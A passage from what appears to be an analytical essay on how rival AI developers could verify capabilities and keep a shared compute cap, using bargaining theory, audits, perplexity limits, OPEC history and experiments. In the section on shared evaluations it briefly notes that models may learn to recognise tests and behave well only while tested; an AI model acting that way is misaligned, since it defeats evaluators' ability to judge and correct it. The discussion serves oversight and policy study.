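If A is strong, its fallback is 3.5 and it gets 3.95 once it has proved its strength. If A is weak, its fallback is 2 and it gets 3.2. With no evidence, B might use the average fallback, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.6, and give A 3.5 in either case. A strong A can then gain 0.45 by offering proof. Once B realises this, it treats an A that offers no proof as weak and gives it 3.2.

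The argument also works when there are more than two possible strengths. Let A's fallback be 2, 2.75 or 3.5, each equally likely. If A stays silent, B at first assumes the average of 2.75, and A gets 3.58. The strongest type can get 3.95 by proving its strength, so it does. The other two types have an average fallback of 2.375, so B now gives a silent A only 3.39. The middle type can get 3.58 with proof, so it proves its strength too, and only the weakest type stays silent.

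Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed it for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. A seller whose product is better than buyers assume will prove it, which makes buyers think less of the sellers who haven't.

### When developers stay silent anyway

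Unravelling depends on A getting something in return for its proof. A gets nothing if B makes a single final offer and takes all the gain.

A test may also reveal secrets, and even a small leak can stop a developer from proving a true claim. If B learns something about A's methods from the test, and this lowers A's payoff by *c* per period, disclosure is worth 3.95 − *c* to a strong A. It can get 3.5 by staying silent, so it will disclose only if *c* is below 0.45.

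B also has to know that A could have proved its strength. If A says that the tester hasn't finished or that its lawyers won't allow disclosure, B can't safely conclude that A is weak.

Strength is also much easier to prove than weakness. A can prove that it has a strong model by showing it to others, but to prove that it has nothing stronger, it would have to open all its computers to inspection. This matters at the reviews of a compute cap, where the ratchet effect gives A a reason to look weak. Unravelling would then require the less capable developers to prove that they aren't hiding stronger models.

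### What an audit is worth to B

When B makes a single offer without knowing A's strength, it offers 2 and averages 3.44 per period. If B knew A's strength, it would offer 2 to a weak A and 3.5 to a strong one, and average:

0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 2.9 = 3.80

Knowing A's type is therefore worth 0.36 per period to B, so B would pay at most that much per period for a perfect audit. If one audit settled the question permanently, B would pay up to 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 for it.

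A less accurate audit is worth much less. Suppose the auditor identifies A's type correctly with probability *q*, whichever type A is. If B follows the auditor's finding, B averages 2.54 + 1.26*q*. At *q* = 0.8 that is 3.55, so the audit is worth 0.11, less than a third as much as a perfect one. Below about 71% accuracy it is worth nothing, because B would do better to ignore the finding and offer 2 as before. Rivals should probably choose one thorough audit over two shallow ones.

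### Disclosure with conditions attached

When A is strong, it might be willing to share its evidence if it knew beforehand how B would use it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can make their commitments depend on one another's, as computer programs could if each could read the other's code. Each agent can also arrange to reveal its private information only if the other has committed to respond in a certain way. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such agents need no mediator to reach a deal that wastes none of the possible gains.

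In the example, A could offer to disclose its test result on the condition that B first promises an even split. B would refuse, because an even split with each type of A gives it an average of 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 2.45 = 2.9, and it gets 3.44 by bidding low. B could instead promise 3.7 to an A that proves it is strong and 2 to any other. A strong A then gets 3.7 instead of 3.5, a weak A still gets 2, and B averages 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 2.7 = 3.72, so no deal fails and nobody is worse off than under the low bid.

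Any promise between 3.5 and 4.4 would have this effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem shows that good outcomes are possible but doesn't determine which one results, so A and B would still have to bargain over the figure. Companies also can't inspect each other's decisions as they could inspect code. They could come close by using an escrow agent. B would deposit signed terms, A would deposit its test result, and the agent would release the result only if B's terms met A's condition. This fails if B can ignore the terms after receiving the result.

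### Counting chips and hours

Compute accounting uses chip purchases, electricity use and data-centre records to track how much computing power a developer has and what it does with it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that before a large training run, companies could report details such as its start and end dates, the expected computing power, the training data, the location of the machines and the model's expected capabilities. Companies already have all this information, so he thinks reporting it would cost little compared with the run.

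A monitor can also check these facts against one another. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of full speed, would take about 29 days to reach the specimen clause's limit of 10²⁶ operations. If its owner reports a 90-day run that stayed below the limit, the monitor should ask what the machines were doing for the other 61 days. Belfield would likewise compare a run's length, computing power, data and expected capability, and ask questions if they were inconsistent.

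Compute accounting misses improvements in how well a developer uses its chips. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year shows how large they can be. The estimate, based on a combined index of benchmarks, was 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this didn't come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

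### Giving every developer the same test

Shared evaluations measure capability more directly. If one tester gives the same tasks to models from A and B under the same conditions, neither developer can choose only the tests on which its model does well. But the tester can evaluate only the models it receives, so B can't know whether A has withheld a better one.

Tests can also become less informative over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes that models had largely mastered the early benchmarks by about the time of GPT-4. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he also expects future models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only during tests, its own developer could misjudge it, as could a rival.

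Developers could share their reasoning as well as their scores. OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities much further. Altman hopes other companies will build on the idea, according to The Free Press Journal. A rival could learn a lot about how OpenAI judges risk by reading a safety case, but would still need someone to check the facts in it.

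### Outside evaluators with staff access

An evaluator who works inside a company for months can observe its conduct as well as test its models. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised outside auditors under the White House accord, but an auditor needn't have this much access.

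METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request the removal only of certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic is creating three levels of outside evaluation, and only METR is at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

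The results of METR's earlier investigation, published on 5 November, suggest how much access can reveal. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research under a separate arrangement that began before the September commitment. It disclosed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. These models made it untenable to argue that Anthropic's underlying pace hadn't changed. Someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that, as Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

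Outsiders could also use the report to judge whether Anthropic had crossed one of its safety thresholds. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the company had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Even with access, some evidence is better than other evidence. Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, but these estimates come from informal polls and interviews. The benchmark figure of 1.9 is more useful to a rival, although it comes from Anthropic's own version of the index.

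METR also had to leave out much of what it learned, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. His argument is plausible, but it suits Anthropic, and the public can't tell how much of the missing material would help a competitor.

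Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. Six people might be enough to check a pause on large training runs, since they would mainly need to know what the biggest clusters were doing. They would have much more trouble finding every improvement that lets Anthropic do more with fewer chips.

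### Telling a third party and nobody else

As an antitrust precaution, companies commonly give evidence to a third party that passes on only its conclusion. This also protects a developer's secrets. Belfield suggests that companies state publicly whether their security meets their commitments, and tell their home government their exact security level.

B needs very little of what A knows. In the example, B only has to learn whether A is strong or weak, and a third party can tell B that without describing A's model. Hiding even this from B would be difficult, because if the third party divided the cap itself, B would infer A's type from whether its own share was 3.2 or 2.45.

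However, B can't check the third party's work, so it has to trust the third party's skill and independence. A Chinese developer, for example, would hardly accept the American government's word about an American rival. A and B would do better to choose the third party together and let it examine both of them by the same method.

### A common limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, the score of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and agree on limits. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A tester shows the model a text it hasn't trained on and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

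log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four tokens, including the right one, would get the same score. A lower score means better prediction.

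OpenAI has used this measure for years to track its pretraining progress. The table gives its published log-perplexity figures. Assuming natural logarithms, the second column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
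| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Do Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki gave neither a figure for the limit nor a starting date.

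Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. The disclosure also fits the unravelling argument, because OpenAI's scores had improved steeply in 2026 and it had good results to show. This doesn't make him insincere, but a developer with disappointing results might not have been so open.

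### Problems with comparing scores

Developers divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can change a model's log-perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln p summed over all tokens is 1,000 for each. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference of 0.2 is almost as large as the 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model that OpenAI associates with groundbreaking results in mathematics.

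*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they should. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the correction was easy. One correction, dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens, would give both models in the example the same score. But Davidmanheim thinks a good-faith proposal shouldn't have left it to a rival to explain why the rule was unfair.

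The test data is a harder problem. OpenAI measured its models on a held-out part of its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify the figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A model trained on similar code will also score higher on the test, whatever its general ability. If OpenAI published the code, every developer could train on it and the test would lose its value. A neutral tester could instead keep several collections of new text secret and replace them regularly.

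Perplexity also largely fails to measure capability gains made after pretraining. Models become much more capable when they reason step by step before answering, but OpenAI concedes that this doesn't lower their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to reasoning and training after pretraining. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted most of that progress.

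Even in pretraining, a better score doesn't always mean a more capable model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a less accurate model can have a lower perplexity. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 in eight cases and 0.4 in two. With two possible answers, the first model is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, but the first has the worse log-perplexity, 0.79 against 0.59, because of its one confident mistake.

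Under a limit, developers would want a worse score. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expects that a developer could raise a model's perplexity with little harm to the capabilities it cares about. For example, it could mix every prediction with 10% random noise spread evenly over all tokens. The model's first choice would stay the same, but its log-perplexity would rise by up to −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, so the developer could report nearly 0.80 for a model at 0.70. A rival that received only the score could not detect this, though a tester with access to the model probably could.

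Davidmanheim thinks pretraining perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless the developer sabotages its score on a particular dataset. He would rather stop all training until there are agreed rules. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, or failing that a delay before deployment, because developers under a capability limit would keep collecting better algorithms. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

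Choosing the size of each step is also difficult. Some text is impossible to predict, so log-perplexity has an unknown minimum above zero. If that minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. OpenAI therefore expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence. Later limits would have to be closer together, but no one knows yet how much closer.

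### How other developers replied

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, which he said was close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is direct because the companies use the same tokens and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use its data. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested measuring bits per byte when companies use different tokens.

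Anthropic had not published equivalent figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He urged it to publish them or explain why it considered perplexity a poor measure. But he noted that Anthropic was in a legally sensitive period after its stock-market listing, which would last until 14 December, and that investors might ask why its prospectus had left the figures out. This kind of innocent explanation stops unravelling, because a rival can't treat Anthropic's silence as a sign of weakness when legal caution may be the reason for it.

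Some outside researchers welcomed the disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Another METR employee, posting in a personal capacity, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

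Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe perplexity, used with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared thresholds. They would make the first threshold depend on *monitorability* (how well people can follow what a model is doing) because more capable models have been harder to monitor. They also accept that applying any such standard will take some judgement.

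That leaves the terms for reopening incomplete. A developer that reaches the limit first will want to show that its monitoring is good enough, and its rivals will want to dispute that. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who would decide. Until the developers agree on that, they could use a perplexity score to determine when to stop, but not when they may continue.

### When an inspection reveals too much

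In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Each side has to reveal enough to prove its compliance, but the same information may help the other side attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to prove compliance but too little to help an attacker. They find evidence that this problem undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

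Iraq shows that the fear of spying through inspections can be reasonable. United Nations inspectors looking for forbidden weapons had to visit sensitive sites, some of which also mattered to the security of the Iraqi leadership. American officials later acknowledged that the United States had used the inspections to spy. But Iraq was also hiding things from the inspectors, so not every objection it made was about security.

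For AI developers, an attack might mean stealing a model, copying a training method or timing a release to do the most damage. Under the looser cap that A and B adopted after C's arrival, each gets 8 from complying and 7.4 from breaking the cap. If inspecting A teaches B a technique that adds more than 0.6 to B's payoff from a sudden breach, B will break the cap, even though the inspection has just shown that A is honest.

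This trade-off differs by instrument. A power meter at a data centre shows B whether a large training run is under way but reveals almost nothing about how A trains its models. An evaluator with staff access could learn how A trains them, which is why Anthropic may remove architectural details from METR's reports. A meter and a few inspectors may be enough to verify a pause on training. Verifying a limit on capability requires deeper access, and therefore stronger guarantees about what the evaluator passes on.

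### What oil exporters claimed about their reserves

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has dealt with private information about capacity for decades. It introduced production quotas in 1982 and made them firmer the next year. Members supplied their own estimates of their oil reserves, and a country with larger reserves could argue for a larger quota.

Reported oil reserves soon jumped. Kuwait raised its estimate by about 40% in the mid-1980s. By 1988, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates had also raised their estimates, with the Emirates roughly tripling its figure. Saudi Arabia then raised its estimate from about 170 billion barrels to more than 250 billion. Together, the six countries added nearly 300 billion barrels to their reported reserves without new discoveries of comparable size.

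Bargaining over quotas is the obvious explanation. When OPEC discussed a formula for dividing production, reserves were among the possible criteria, so no member wanted to report smaller reserves than its rivals. Several countries then kept pumping oil for years while their reserve estimates hardly changed, which suggests that nobody was updating the estimates from measurements.

But there are other explanations for the increases. Foreign companies had run many of the fields until the 1970s, and their estimates may have been too cautious. Venezuela began to count very heavy oil it had previously left out. Iran and Iraq were at war, and each had reasons of prestige to match the other's figure. OPEC also never adopted a fixed formula that turned reserves into quotas, so a higher figure brought no automatic reward. Saudi Arabia had outside specialists examine its reserves before its national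 oil company was listed on the stock market in 2019, and they supported a figure of more than 260 billion barrels. The revisions show that members had an incentive to exaggerate, but they don't show how much of the increase was false.

OPEC now judges each member's production using estimates from outside agencies as well as the member's own reports. Capacity is harder to establish, because unused capacity doesn't show up in tanker traffic. In 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up an agreement between OPEC and its partners until the others raised the baseline used to set its quota.

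In 2023 the group asked three consultancies to assess the capacity of Angola, Nigeria and Congo. Nigeria received a higher target for 2024 than its provisional one. Angola received a target of 1.11 million barrels a day, insisted on 1.18 million and left OPEC. The consultants could help establish how much Angola could produce, but they couldn't make it accept the resulting target. In November 2025 the group nevertheless approved a procedure for assessing its members' maximum sustainable capacity, to guide the baselines for 2027.

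Even an accurate assessment can encourage the wrong behaviour. A country whose quota depends on its capacity has a reason to drill wells it doesn't intend to use. Developers that divide a compute cap according to proven capability would have a similar reason to build stronger models before each assessment. A and B could avoid this by basing their shares on what each had built by a date before the talks began.

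## Making the revised agreement hold

A developer will accept a new deal if it beats the fallback, but will keep it only if complying also beats cheating for a period and facing the consequences, which is a harder test. Under the looser cap that A and B adopted after C's arrival, each gets 3.2 per period when both comply, and a developer that breaks the cap gets 4.4, so cheating gains it 1.2 before the other can respond. We assume the gain is 1.2 however A and B divide the cap.

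When B had to make a single offer without knowing A's strength, its best offer was 2, which a weak A would accept. But A wouldn't keep that deal. Complying is worth 2/0.4 = 5 to A. If A breaks the cap at once, it gets 3.2 in the first period and 2 in every later one, which is worth 3.2 + 3 = 6.2.

### Why a threat to race forever is weak

An equal split looks safer, but it can fail if a developer expects to be forgiven for breaking the cap. Complying is worth 8 to each developer, and breaking the cap is worth 7.4 if the other responds by racing forever. If A breaks the cap, apologises and proposes that both return to it, however, B gains 3 by forgiving A, because the cap is worth 8 to each of them from then on and racing is worth 5. If A expects B to forgive it, breaking the cap is worth 4.4 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.2 to A, which is more than the 8 it gets by complying.

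B's threat would be believable, as it was under the original pause, if the two developers never spoke, but they can talk and change course together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that threats that hurt both sides would deter parties who could renegotiate after a breach. They call an agreement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads the parties to a point where both would rather switch to what it prescribes in some other situation. An agreement that punishes a breach with endless racing fails this test, because both developers would rather act as if the breach had never happened.

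Some researchers doubt that the parties will always take the better option. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the talks themselves and shows that a proposal that would help both parties can be deterred if they expect that the proposer will be treated worse afterwards and that whoever refuses will be rewarded. A might then be afraid to suggest returning to the cap. For this to happen, A and B must share a fairly elaborate understanding of how to treat such proposals, which rival companies with a new agreement probably won't have.

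### A penalty that the other developer wants to collect

Farrell and Maskin's solution is a penalty that hurts the violator and benefits the other party. After A breaks the cap, only A complies for one period. Then both return to the cap. During the penalty period A gets 0.8 and B gets 4.4, so B prefers the penalty to forgiving A immediately and getting 3.2.

A has to be willing to go through with it. Accepting the penance is worth:

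0.8 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6

If A races instead, it gets 2 in that period and still owes the penance in the next one:

2 + 0.6 × 5.6 = 5.36

A therefore accepts. The penance also deters the original violation, since breaking the cap is now worth 4.4 + 0.6 × 5.6 = 7.76, less than the 8 from complying.

A harsher penalty would fail. Two periods of complying alone, followed by a return to the cap, would be worth 0.8 + 0.48 + 2.88 = 4.16 to A. A would refuse, because it could get 5 by racing forever. The parties should therefore work out in advance how large a penalty a violator would accept, since an angry partner is likely to demand too much.

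Farrell and Maskin's general scheme has the same structure. The penance lasts for a set number of periods and starts again if the violator cheats during it. If the other party fails to carry out the penalty, that party is punished instead of the original violator. In a prisoner's dilemma, a scheme like this can support any division that gives both parties more than their fallbacks, if they are patient enough.

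Unequal deals are harder to sustain under other kinds of competition. Farrell and Maskin find that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit under a renegotiation-proof agreement only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that its rival can't punish it without giving up some profit itself. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The calculation for A and B doesn't depend on that proof, because each step can be checked directly.

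A practical drawback of the penance is that B exceeds the cap while A makes amends, which may be dangerous for everyone else. A could give up computing power instead. If A keeps only 0.8 of the 6.4 available under the cap for one period, B gets 5.6. A is no worse off than under the original penance, B gains another 1.2, and neither exceeds the cap.

The other drawback is that B profits from A's violations and so has a reason to invent them. A neutral monitor should decide whether a violation has occurred.

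### How often the monitor must catch a violation

The calculation so far assumes that B always finds out. Let *d* be the probability that the monitor catches a violation by the end of the period. If it doesn't, A returns to complying and keeps its gain. Breaking the cap is then worth:

4.4 + 0.6 × [5.6*d* + 8(1−*d*)] = 9.2 − 1.44*d*

This is no more than 8 when *d* is at least 0.83, so the monitor has to catch at least five in six violations. The same threshold applies during the penance, since A would again gain 1.2 by secretly racing. If the threat to race forever were believable, catching two in three would be enough. Replacing that threat with a milder penalty that the parties will really impose therefore requires better monitoring.

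In Gan's scenario for two countries, catching about a third of secret advances was enough to deter cheating, because a country gained only 0.7 by cheating successfully and lost 1.5 if caught. A, by contrast, gains 1.2 by cheating and loses 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 in today's terms if caught, so it will cheat unless it is very likely to be caught.

False alarms raise the share of violations the monitor must catch to deter cheating. If it wrongly accuses an honest developer 5% of the time, it has to catch nearly 90% of real violations, because a developer that complies may still be penalized. Delay weakens deterrence even more. If the monitor catches every violation but takes two periods to do so, A can break the cap twice before the penalty applies. Including what A receives after the penalty, this is worth 4.4 + 2.64 + 2.02 = 9.06, so A is not deterred.

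### How much a pledge can hold

Any developer can always choose to race. Without a court or a regulator, nobody can impose anything worse on it than a permanent lapse of the agreement, which leaves it with its fallback. This gives a minimum that every pledge has to meet. A developer with a share *x* and a fallback *f* complies when:

*x*/0.4 ≥ *x* + 1.2 + 0.6*f*/0.4

This simplifies to *x* ≥ *f* + 0.8, so each developer must get at least 0.8 more per period than its fallback. The fallbacks in the table come from the earlier bargaining example.

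| | A is weak | A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Fallbacks of A and B** | 2 and 2 | 3.5 and 2 |
| **Total needed for both to accept** | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| **Total needed for both to comply** | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| **Total available under the cap** | 6.4 | 6.4 |

If A is weak, a pledge can hold, though only 0.8 is left to bargain over. If A is strong, the deal still gives the two developers 0.9 more than racing does, but making both comply would take 7.1. The deal gives them only 6.4 in total, so no division of it works. Better testing can't solve this problem, because at least one of them will cheat even if A proves exactly how strong it is and B offers a fair share.

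Now suppose that a violator also has to pay an enforceable penalty P, and that every violation is detected. The gain from cheating falls to 1.2 − P, and each developer needs only two-thirds of that above its fallback. Both comply when:

5.5 + 2 × (2/3) × (1.2 − P) ≤ 6.4

This gives P ≥ 0.525. At that minimum, they have to split the gain evenly, with 3.95 for A and 2.45 for B. If A insisted on 4.2, B would get only 0.2 more than its fallback, and the penalty would have to be at least 0.9. A penalty of 1.2 would protect any division both accepted.

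The penalty needn't be large. A developer that complies alone under the equal split loses 2.4, so damages covering that loss would be more than four times the required penalty of 0.525. If violations always ended the agreement and B could recover 2.4 in court, B would need to win only about 22% of the time. Antitrust law is the bigger obstacle, because it may lead a court to refuse to enforce the agreement at all.

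A penalty also discourages developers from signing in bad faith. Suppose B offers a share of 2.8, the least that makes a weak A comply. A strong A gets 3.5/0.4 = 8.75 by refusing and racing. If it signs and immediately breaks the cap, it gets 4 in the first period and 3.5 in every later one, for a total value of 4 + 5.25 = 9.25. Without a penalty, B therefore can't treat A's signature on a pledge as evidence that A is weak. With a penalty of more than 0.5, a strong A would do better to refuse.

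Amodei has argued that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law", according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The example partly supports him. A pledge can work when the agreement is worth much more to every party than racing. When it is worth only a little more, as it is with a strong A, the parties need an outside penalty or a way to reduce the gain from cheating.

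Faster detection can make a pledge hold without any penalty. If the monitor reports twice as often, a developer that cheats has half as long to profit before the agreement lapses. Each developer then needs only about 0.35 above its fallback, and the total required with a strong A falls from 7.1 to 6.2. Greater patience has a similar effect. With reports at the original intervals, a patience of about 0.73 would be enough.

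These results depend on several simplifications. A strong A probably gains more than 1.2 by breaking the cap, because it has a better model to exploit, so the penalty would need to be larger. B's fallback may also be worse against a strong A, which would make B more reliable. If one period of racing gives A a permanent lead, later penalties may not matter to it.

### What people do after a partner cheats

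Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested whether the chance to renegotiate ruins cooperation. They recruited 346 American undergraduates to act as competing firms, although the instructions used neutral labels. In each round, a student played a two-period game with a new partner, choosing a low, medium or high price in each period.

If both players chose the high price throughout, each earned 180 points. A player who undercut the other in the first period earned 144 points if both then chose the low price, but 234 if the victim forgave the cheating and both chose the high price. The threat of punishment in the second period could therefore deter cheating, but punishing also lowered the victim's own earnings. Players who could talk between the periods should have agreed to forgive, and since everyone could foresee this, cooperation in the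 first period should have collapsed.

The students played ten rounds without communicating. By the tenth, 86% chose the low price in the first period and 4% the high price. Cooper and Kühn then allowed different kinds of communication in up to ten more rounds.

| Communication allowed | High price in the first period by the end | Victims who still chose the high price in the second period |
|---|---|---|
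| **None** | Almost nobody | No agreements to break |
| **Set messages about the first period** | Almost nobody | 9% |
| **Set messages about both periods** | 12% | 33% |
| **Free chat before the game** | 72% | 45% |
| **Free chat before the game and between periods** | Most players, in every round | 65% |

Players who could chat between the periods forgave more often, as the theory predicts. Yet they also cooperated the most, even though cheating was usually profitable. Cooper and Kühn think this is because victims could tell the cheats off, which 73% of victims did.

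This explanation fits the data, but it is partly a guess, because the honest players never said they feared a scolding. Of the 76 students in this group, 56 were never scolded, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49% of theirs, and being scolded didn't improve their behaviour. Cooperation survived because there were few such players. In a follow-up experiment, players could renegotiate only through set messages, which left no room for insults, and renegotiation neither helped nor hurt.

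Threats made before the game also worked if they were severe enough. Among players who could chat only beforehand, receiving an explicit threat of the low price reduced the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Players limited to set messages made explicit threats even more often, but 90% of them threatened only the medium price. A player who cheated would then earn 114 + 90 = 204, still more than the 180 from cooperating, and these threats had no effect. Companies could easily make the same mistake by choosing a penalty that sounds serious without working out whether it removes the gain from cheating.

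Cooper and Kühn doubt that their result applies directly to companies. Firms may select for different kinds of people, executives may regard breaking a promise to a rival as part of the game, and managers may care more about their colleagues' opinion than a competitor's. An AI company whose staff believe in the agreement might be more sensitive to reproach than an ordinary firm, but the experiment can't show that.

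*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested races directly. Its 338 participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. They were much more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often, although the evidence for this was statistically weaker.

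The researchers did not preregister either pattern as a hypothesis, so both need confirmation. They still suggest that an agreement may break down through imitation. One breach can lead a rival to respond in kind, even when everyone knows the danger.

### When voluntary safety commitments spread

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) presents an evolutionary model of when such commitments would spread among developers. In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. They tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best strategy. Developing safely is slower and costs more, but an unsafe developer that wins may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

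In the main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. The model's formulas then give three ranges of risk:

- When the chance of disaster is below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also gives the developers the highest total payoff.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any help.

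Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers commit to safety before the race. A developer could sign and comply, sign and cheat, or refuse to sign. If both signed and one cheated, either the other developer or an outside institution could slow the cheater. Nobody punished a developer for refusing to sign. Some developers that signed would also punish cheaters, and they raced whenever their partner refused to commit.

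Commitments reduced unsafe development in the middle range, where they were needed. They worked best when punishment did little harm to the punisher and much more to the violator, for example when it slowed the punisher by 0.3 and the violator by 1. When it slowed both by 1, some developers signed a commitment and then broke it. An institution could punish violators instead, but cutting its penalty from 1 to 0.5 weakened the results. A commitment therefore needed a partner that could identify a breach and a penalty that harmed the violator more than whoever imposed it.

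The freedom not to commit was useful too. Punishing all unsafe development, even by developers that had promised nothing, also suppressed risks worth taking. When one developer refused to commit, the other knew not to hold back for a partner that wouldn't do the same. This is a reason for A and B to make withdrawal acceptable, so that a developer that wants to race says so instead of staying in and cheating.

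The model makes several optimistic assumptions about AI pledges. It assumes that developers see each other's violations and can slow a cheat from 1.5 times the safe speed to half of it. No company can slow a rival this way, although a government that controlled the rival's chip supply might. The model also counts only the developers' payoffs and assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer. If a disaster would hurt everyone, a 30% risk would hardly be worth taking for faster innovation. The model doesn't include private information about capabilities or let the developers change the terms, so it supports adding penalties to pledges but doesn't show that a renegotiated pledge would survive.

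### What repeated loosening teaches

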